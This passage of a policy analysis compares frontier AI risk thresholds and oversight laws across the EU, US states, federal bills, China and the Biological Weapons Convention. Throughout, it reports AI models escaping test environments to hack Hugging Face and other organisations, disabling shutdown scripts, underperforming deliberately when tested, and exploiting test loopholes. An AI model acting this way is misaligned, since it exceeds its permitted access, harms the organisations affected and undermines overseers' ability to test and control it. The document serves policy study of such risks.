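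A host government has less power over a model than over an aircraft like the Boeing 737 MAX, which it can keep out by closing its airspace. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but someone in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. The EU's influence on what a company does worldwide may therefore matter more than its power to ban. That influence is not guaranteed, because a company that handles legal requirements in separate documents, as Anthropic does, can satisfy the AI Office without changing the thresholds it applies elsewhere.

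The Commission also needs people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The Code's drafters wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and complained that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as the model for hiring, although the institute has no regulation to enforce.

### Do the EU's rules reach unreleased models?

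In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

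Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. On this view, the Act's duties apply to models on the market, so an accident during testing can fall outside them.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a different position in October. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act starts to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act is meant to make companies assess risks before anything goes wrong, but on this reading the duty would begin only afterwards. A company could then argue that it hadn't neglected its duty because the duty didn't yet apply.

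The Code goes further than either reading. Both companies have signed it, and signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also promise to protect unreleased weights from insiders, including the model itself. But they can run lighter tests during development and need to complete the full assessment only before release. The companies might also argue that the Commission can't fine them for breaking a voluntary promise on a matter outside the Act.

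By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open them that month but might wait until January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg added that the cases could raise tensions with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. A host government that wants to change a company's behaviour may therefore also have to argue with the company's home government.

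### California's definition of catastrophe

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia have their headquarters in California. The state isn't a home government in the Seoul sense, which refers to countries, but it has passed a frontier AI law, which the federal government has not done. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the definition on which the law rests. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

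- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could already get in similar form from somewhere other than an AI model of this kind.

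The condition about human oversight seems to exclude some very damaging attacks from the definition. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into hospital networks, picks each target itself, approves each step, and does $2 billion of damage. The attack seems to fall outside the definition because the model acted under human oversight, didn't help with one of the listed weapons, and didn't escape anyone's control. Yet this is close to the danger that most worried federal officials in June 2026. Ten separate attacks that each did $500 million of damage would also fall outside the definition, because the law's damage threshold applies to each incident separately.

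The legislature lowered one threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 and kept the other at $1 billion, according to California State Assembly analyses of an earlier and a later version of the bill. The earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires a company to describe how it approaches the use of third parties.

The main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must comply with that framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.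 A company that breaks these rules, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, faces civil penalties.

SB 53 gives officials no power to reject a threshold, order a company to lower it, or block a release. But California is clearer than the EU about internal models. Companies must cover risks from their own use of a model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks about every three months. The rules on reporting accidents are weaker. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so companies probably wouldn't have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

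SB 53 contains three provisions on alignment with outside rules, none of which mentions a treaty:

- A framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't specify which standards or how closely a threshold should follow them.
- The emergency office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.
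- By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to take thresholds in international standards into account, but it must *align* with a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes.

The third provision is a rare case of a law that spells out what alignment involves. It ranks a federal definition above an international one, but allows a departure where the federal definition would defeat the purpose of the state's law. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model meets a definition. All this applies to which models the law covers, while companies still set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

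### New York and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, this version was narrower than California's law in one way, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, whereas California's law requires only a material contribution.

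The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments. These dropped the ban on release, which would have let a court decide that a particular risk was too high, and brought the text close to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a federal draft with the state laws, treats their definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk as largely the same. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

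Bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. So far that consensus covers publishing a framework but not the thresholds in it, so two companies can both comply with thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

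South Korea, home to Naver and Samsung, brought its AI Basic Act into force on 22 January 2026. Under the act, developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report to the science ministry. The act selects systems for these duties by computing power, as California does, and leaves developers to judge what risk is acceptable. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The law puts little pressure on Naver, whose framework has no capability threshold, to add one.

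### Federal bills that would let someone stop a model

Several bills in the US Congress would go further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the oldest, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers to submit models above 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and only Congress could approve a change to that threshold.

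The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents in structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not have covered it.

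The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced the same day by a Republican and a Democrat, is the most detailed. It keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but fills some of the gaps. It counts help with a "cyber weapon", which would probably cover the gang that attacked hospitals, and it treats any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, including how they identify thresholds. This could give the US government its first real means of influencing where all the large American developers set their thresholds.

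The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. The company could demand a hearing before the department, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new written finding. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. In return, no other part of the federal government could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, officials would have had to justify suspending Fable 5 in writing, unless they could persuade a court that export control was a separate ground.

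In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching its own draft bill to US lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Politico spoke to three people with knowledge of the effort. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

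An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents proposals from a framework the company published earlier in the year. In that framework, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage" and describes this definition as consistent with existing state law. The reported draft defines "significant" numerically.

After the suspension in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in having a judge stand between the government and its models, but that doesn't make the proposal unreasonable. A judge would have asked officials for the evidence they never published, and they would have had difficulty presenting a bypass that exposed a few software flaws as an imminent billion-dollar risk. But a judge needs time, and there might not be much if a model really were about to help someone start an epidemic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law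 & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and it is unclear how one would affect SB 53. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to survive. She has published a summary of that change but not the new text. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White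 House.

### Is a definition of catastrophe a threshold?

California's criterion of "more than 50 people or $1 billion", which has spread to the federal bills, specifies only how severe a harm must be. A threshold for intolerable risk must also specify a likelihood, which the California law describes only as "foreseeable and material".

Take three invented models. The first has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people. The second has a 1 in a million chance of causing the same accident. The third is certain to cause 40 deaths a year, one at a time. Their expected deaths per year are

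$$0.1 \times 60 = 6, \qquad 10^{-6} \times 60 = 0.00006, \qquad 40 \times 1 = 40$$

The third model poses no catastrophic risk under the law, even though it does the most harm. The first presumably does. The second may too, depending on what "material" means, and the developer is the first to decide that. Britain's nuclear limits, by contrast, cover both severity and likelihood.

A threshold for intolerable risk also needs something to happen when a model exceeds it. The laws and the two most developed proposals differ most on this:

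| Law or proposal | Who decides how much risk is too much | What follows if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, with a justification that the AI Office can challenge | The developer must hold the model back or reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework provides |
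| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed evaluators and the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge can suspend the model |

SB 53 requires companies to have a policy on a subject it defines, but it doesn't set an intolerable-risk threshold. The law makes that policy enforceable, which improves on the Seoul commitments but gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will pause" can break the law by not pausing, a risk it can almost entirely avoid by writing "we will consider our options" instead. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, which may well be the true ones, but the law discouraged the change only by requiring a published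 justification.

The FRONTIER Act does set a test of tolerability. Mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The test treats no level of danger as too high in itself. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people (10,000 expected deaths a year) might pass if the company could show that it would probably save 100,000 lives through new medicines. Most people would want to know who made those estimates, and many would object to the gamble even if the estimates were right. The nuclear safety goals rule out this kind of trade-off by capping the risk to a plant's neighbours, however much electricity the plant produces.

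EU law comes closer than any other law in force to setting an intolerable-risk threshold, because a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must hold back the model or fix the problem, and a regulator can dispute the signatory's finding. But there is no official decision on what counts as acceptable. The Commission could decide this case by case. If it told a company that a safety margin was too small, or that a tier of 40 percentage points was too high, other developers, most of them headquartered outside Europe, would have a figure to work from.

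## China: state guidance, technical standards and red lines

China regulates its AI companies closely, but its clearest thresholds for catastrophic risk are voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote them with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, made the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to set thresholds. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have the same home government but made no such promise.

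### The Shanghai framework

The idea of red and yellow lines goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed yellow lines as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia built their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework on it in July 2025 and published version 2.0 a year later. A *red line* is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, which makes it an intolerable-risk threshold in the Seoul sense. A *yellow line* is an early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only standard safeguards. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, and in the red zone the developer should restrict its development or release. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

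*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the biological red lines from the first version: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Read literally, this is very strict, since even a good textbook lowers those barriers a little. The phrase doesn't specify whose barriers matter, how far they must fall, or what to compare the model with. How strict the red line is in practice therefore depends largely on the tests, which include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. Such tests can show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not that a person would get further with the model than without it. Anthropic had the same problem with its own quick biology tests. Tests of this kind seem better suited to a yellow line than a red one.

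The laboratory published its first test results in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested models in seven risk areas:

- No model crossed a red line in any of the seven.
- No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research.
- Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

These results are well over a year old and are weak evidence about today's models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report the following February under the same title.

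The finding on persuasion also shows how little official standing the framework has. A model in the yellow zone is supposed to get extra protection and oversight before its developer goes further. Most models were already in that zone, and nobody had the authority to make their developers comply. The laboratory and Concordia, neither of which is a regulator, offered the framework as an example for developers to adopt.

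### Has Zhipu kept its Seoul promise?

Zhipu had published no safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's count. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., November 2026) is the nearest thing to one. It adapts the Shanghai framework to models whose weights anyone can download. Three of its eight contributors work at Zhipu and the rest at Concordia.

The document adopts the Shanghai red lines and recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses one. But it addresses developers in general and doesn't place any of Zhipu's models in a zone or commit Zhipu to stopping, so the promise still looks unkept 21 months after the deadline.

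The document comes closer to the Seoul wording than the Western frameworks do in that it cites guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee and describes itself as aligned with the kind of assessment that a United Nations scientific panel recommends. But neither source is a treaty, and citing a government's guidance isn't the same as getting its input. The acknowledgements mention workshop participants and six reviewers, but no government body.

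### Thresholds for models that anyone can download

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Since anyone who downloads such a model can strip its safeguards, Tse and colleagues would judge it by what a well-resourced team could make it do after retraining. They would also set its thresholds at a lower level of capability than those for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

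They also make the threshold depend on *societal resilience*, how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when its capabilities, the people who might exploit them and the settings in which it runs create more risk than society can absorb. This gives governments an indirect way to move a threshold. If China required every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders, a model that helps people design viruses would be less dangerous there, and developers could accept more capable models.

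Published weights reach every country at once, including those where nobody checks DNA orders. Tse and colleagues, however, refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", in the singular. A cautious developer of a downloadable model would have to use the least resilient country the model could reach as its benchmark, and a home government has no obvious reason to ask for that.

One account cites Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of caution in practice. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The account mentions no government involvement in Zhipu's decision, whereas OpenAI's earlier staged release of GPT-5.6 followed a White House request.

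Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their risk analysis because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. This choice is open to question, since they also point out that a developer can't recall a published model or force a fix on everyone who runs it. Both limits would matter a great deal if the model began to resist its users.

### The state's own instruments

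The main official guidance comes from the same standards committee, TC260. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has replaced it every September since. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) lists leading companies among those who worked on version 2.0. In Seoul, by contrast, the plan was for governments to contribute to the companies' documents.

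TC260's passages on loss of control have become less hypothetical with each version of its framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two versions. In 2024 TC260 wrote that it couldn't rule out a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported cases of models disabling shutdown scripts, deliberately doing worse when they detected a test, and breaking out of test environments into real systems. It also recognises that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. A developer can't show that a model is below a risk threshold if the model is hiding what it can do.

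Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, and version 3.0 grades them by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Developers and users should then match their safeguards to the grade. The principles also call for timely action against risks to human survival, but they don't specify how likely a disaster must be before anyone has to act. TC260 calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk, which suggests it doesn't think such rules exist yet. It also calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

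In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to improve how they detect and block misbehaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The government has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, said it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* reported that the agency also wants safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. Such standards could cover models before release, which the EU's AI Act may not do. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* adds that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and that companies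 would get a transition period. The government also plans to keep encouraging open development until 2030, so a legal threshold that stopped companies from publishing model weights would conflict with that policy.

| Instrument | Standing | Does it contain a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework | Recommendation | Yes, red and yellow lines |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Official guidance | It lists and grades risks, but its principles give no stopping point |
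| May 2026 policy on agents | Duties for developers | None reported; it names risks and requires controls |
| Planned AI law and life-cycle standards | Announced in November 2026 | Unknown, since there is no published text |

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

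Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should always remain under human control, so the general concern was not new. The mention of human survival and the claim that the signs are already visible stand out more. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

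The essay gives the warning one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and doesn't call for slower development. But the journal, Qiushi, repeated the sentence word for word on its website on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently didn't regard it as a slip. The warning makes a legal threshold for loss of control easier to propose in China, although nobody has yet published one.

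### Do Chinese and Western thresholds converge?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The table sets some of the Chinese and Western texts side by side.

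| Danger | China | United States and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Shanghai red line on lowering barriers to harmful agents | OpenAI measures help to a novice against the tools of 2021 |
| Chemical | A separate red line in Shanghai's version 2.0 | Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons together |
| Cyber | Shanghai red and yellow lines; TC260 lists attacks that agents start on their own | OpenAI's "Critical" level; a classified US threshold |
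| Loss of control | Shanghai red line; TC260 lists it as a risk | A risk that the EU Code requires companies to assess; part of California's definition of catastrophe |

The subjects overlap. Shanghai's list is closer to the EU's than to Washington's because the EU Code also covers manipulation, while the White House Accord and California's law don't.

But the thresholds may be set at different levels. A model that gives real help to a biology graduate but none to a novice would probably cross the Shanghai red line as worded, but not G42's threshold, which concerns someone with only introductory biology. Nobody outside government can compare the levels for cyberattacks, because the American threshold is secret.

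GCSP also sees agreement on computing power and says TC260 has a special tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't quote the wording. The three factors in TC260's current grading principle don't include training computation. The Shanghai researchers were building on Anthropic's policy, so the texts did not emerge "independently", as the commentary claims. Borrowing may be a good way to reach a common standard, but it is weaker evidence that each country found the same answer by itself.

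Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. That seems right, though it concerns experts rather than thresholds. In remarks at the Seoul summit, published by Concordia AI, he had called for an international consensus on red lines. Qing Yuan writes that countries still have no basis for recognising each other's systems for grading risk.

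### State-linked laboratories and binding rules

Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on the Chinese state, which wants its AI industry to grow and so has a reason to prefer reassuring test results. Zhipu helped write the recommendations for releasing models like its own. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

The usual reply is that the law binds Chinese companies, while others have only made promises. Global Times' *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, an opinion piece in a state-linked newspaper, points out that since 2023 services able to influence public opinion have had to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. Companies had registered 868 services by April 2026, and the regulator has run campaigns against products that broke the rules. American developers face no comparable regulation at home.

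But the rules in the article concern public opinion, training data, users' identities and the labelling of AI content. None of them, as described, limits how much a model may help with a weapon. The contrast with voluntary pledges has also weakened since 2024, because the EU and California now have binding laws on catastrophic risk. Chinese regulation shows that the government could enforce a threshold if it adopted one, which most home governments have not shown.

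Open weights offer a better answer to doubts about independence, because foreign researchers can test the models. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Frontier Security, a US-based organisation, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploiting a loophole in its test environment. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American developers debate, and this finding suggests that it is. A host government can check an open-weight model against any threshold it chooses without asking Moonshot or Beijing, but if the model fails, nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded.

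## The Biological Weapons Convention: what aligning a threshold with a treaty would mean

Most developers with capability thresholds have one for substantial help towards a biological weapon, and all six home governments of the Seoul companies are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. This makes the Convention the easiest treaty on which to test the Seoul provision that thresholds should "align" with international agreements. The companies never defined "align", and it has at least three plausible meanings, which give quite different results.

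### What states must and must not do

The Convention has been in force since 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, quotes Article I, under which states undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne would be hard to justify. The article doesn't expressly forbid using a biological weapon, but the parties have since declared that use would break the treaty, because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

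Under Article III, a state may not transfer the banned items to any recipient, or in any way assist another state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire them. Read literally, neither rule covers advice to a lone terrorist, including advice from a chatbot. The rule on transfers covers terrorists but concerns only agents, toxins, weapons and equipment, while the rule on assistance would cover advice but mentions only states and international organisations.

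Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. It is the article that most clearly obliges a government to act on private companies and individuals. But the duty depends on where somebody makes the weapon. The United States must stop a person from making one in Ohio, while its duty is much less clear if somebody abroad makes one with the help of an American AI model.

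UN Security Council Resolution 1540 fills part of this gap. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that the resolution is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. According to the summary in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, states must not support in any form non-state actors that try to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A legal analysis from Chatham House, a British policy institute, adds that states must outlaw these activities, as well as assisting or financing them. They must also control related materials, for example at their borders and through export rules.

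The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control lists. If a home government listed a model because it could help someone design a biological weapon, the resolution would oblige that government to keep the model from spreading. A government could therefore bring frontier AI under an existing international duty without negotiating a new agreement. The American government came close to this in June 2026 when it used export-control law against two Anthropic models, although its concern was hacking.

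These duties bind a company only through domestic law. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organisation to do so. A developer whose model gives a terrorist useful advice has usually not knowingly assisted the terrorist. A company could therefore obey this law without setting any threshold.

### Three readings of "align"

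Two hypothetical companies measure how much a model raises novices' success rate in a harmless laboratory task. One withholds the model if the increase reaches 5 percentage points, and the other only if it reaches 60. Which threshold aligns with the Convention?

**The threshold permits nothing the treaty forbids.** Both companies pass, because releasing a model is not the same as stockpiling an agent and neither company is a state. A framework would fail if it let the company help a government's weapons programme, however little the model contributed, because Article III has no exemption for small amounts of help. It would also fail if it let staff test the model's instructions by growing a pathogen in larger quantities than any protective research needs. These limits apply to customers and experiments, so they don't help anybody choose between 5 points and 60.

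**The threshold serves the treaty's purpose.** In the Convention's preamble (text published by the American nonprofit NTI), the parties declare that they want to exclude completely the possibility of anyone using biological agents as weapons, and that "no effort should be spared to minimize this risk". This is stricter than the British rule for nuclear operators, who may stop reducing risk once further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. On this reading, the company with the 5-point threshold does better than its rival. But a 1-point threshold would be better still, and releasing nothing would be best, so a company can't work out from the purpose alone how low to set its threshold.

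Under Article X of the Convention, the parties also promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. If the cautious company's model refused every question about viruses, a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi could fairly complain that the company was frustrating one of the treaty's purposes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports the same argument among governments at talks in August, where some stressed access to materials and expertise and others defended their right to refuse transfers that could contribute to a weapon.

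**The threshold equals a level that states have agreed.** Aircraft makers have something like this in the international minimum standards for airworthiness. The Convention sets no such level, whether as a tolerable probability of attack, a number of deaths, or an amount of help that would be too much. Its closest phrase, "types and in quantities", has no figures attached. Neither company can pass or fail, because the Convention gives no number to compare with 5 or 60.

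States could agree on a level, but they would have to bargain over it. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Any government with AI developers to protect would be tempted to do the same. Lewis thinks a formal agreement on AI and biological weapons is unlikely. It would require a shared sense of the threat, like the one the Cuban missile crisis created about nuclear weapons, and a shared will to act on it. He adds that every extra participant makes agreement harder, and the Convention has 189 parties.

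This leaves serving the treaty's purpose as the most useful reading of alignment for now. A company could explain how its threshold makes a biological weapon less likely, why it didn't choose a lower one, and how legitimate scientists can still get help. The Seoul commitments already require companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds, so this would add little work. But it would be easy to give a weak explanation, because almost any threshold serves the treaty's purpose a little.

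### Can a company align a tolerable risk with an absolute ban?

A threshold for intolerable risk implies that the risk below it is tolerable. In the invented example with a government cap, a model could add 0.0008 mass-casualty attacks a year and still comply. The Convention's wording, "never in any circumstances", seems to allow only a threshold of zero.

One answer is that the ban and the threshold regulate different things. A state can fully obey Articles I and III by not having a weapons programme and not assisting anyone else's. Article IV concerns what other people might do on its territory, and no government can reduce that risk to nothing. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but doesn't break that duty merely because a genocide happens. If the same holds for Article IV, a government can fulfil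 it by taking serious precautions, and an AI threshold could be one of them. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), likewise treats the biological risks of general-purpose models as a matter of prevention, in the same chapter as the screening of DNA orders.

The answer seems right for governments but suits developers less well, because it depends on telling innocent users from guilty ones. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) describes biological tools as a near-ideal example of dual-use technology, and using one reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. The article describes how Anthropic tried to judge intent in cases of possible misuse that it disclosed in September 2026. The company considered the pathogen involved, the model's capability, the user's country, the credibility of their institution, and whether they were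 hiding their identity or location. In one case its model, Claude, supplied information because the research was explicitly about attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not stopped all activity that could contribute to a weapon. Developers need a threshold for what a model can do because they will sometimes be wrong about who is using it.

Intending a harm also differs from foreseeing it. Suppose a company with 100 million users calculates that its model will probably help one terrorist group over the next ten years. The company foresees this harm but doesn't intend it. Assisting a group was easier to distinguish from failing to prevent its actions when assistance meant shipping a fermenter to a known customer.

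The Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments, is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government in the United Arab Emirates, and it publishes the weights of its Falcon models. If one of these models helped another country's biological weapons programme, other governments could ask whether the Emirates had assisted that programme in breach of Article III. The question wouldn't arise in the same way for Anthropic or Mistral, which are private companies.

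### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues at Berkeley offer some of the most specific public figures for a biological or chemical threshold. They call intolerable risks absolute and see no benefit that could justify dropping reasonable efforts to avoid them. Yet they set the threshold above zero, some way short of the outcome they want to prevent, to leave a margin of safety. This is a reasonable way to combine a threshold with a ban if the margin is large enough.

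They would not derive the threshold directly from the probability of a catastrophe, because estimates of that probability are too contested. One study they cite put pandemics caused by laboratory accidents at anywhere from one in 560 years to one in 13,000 years. Instead, they recommend *uplift studies*, in which volunteers with and without the model plan a fictitious attack and experts grade the plans. A model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

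- raises the attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes non-experts at least halfway to the level of experts, if that is a gain of at least 10 points

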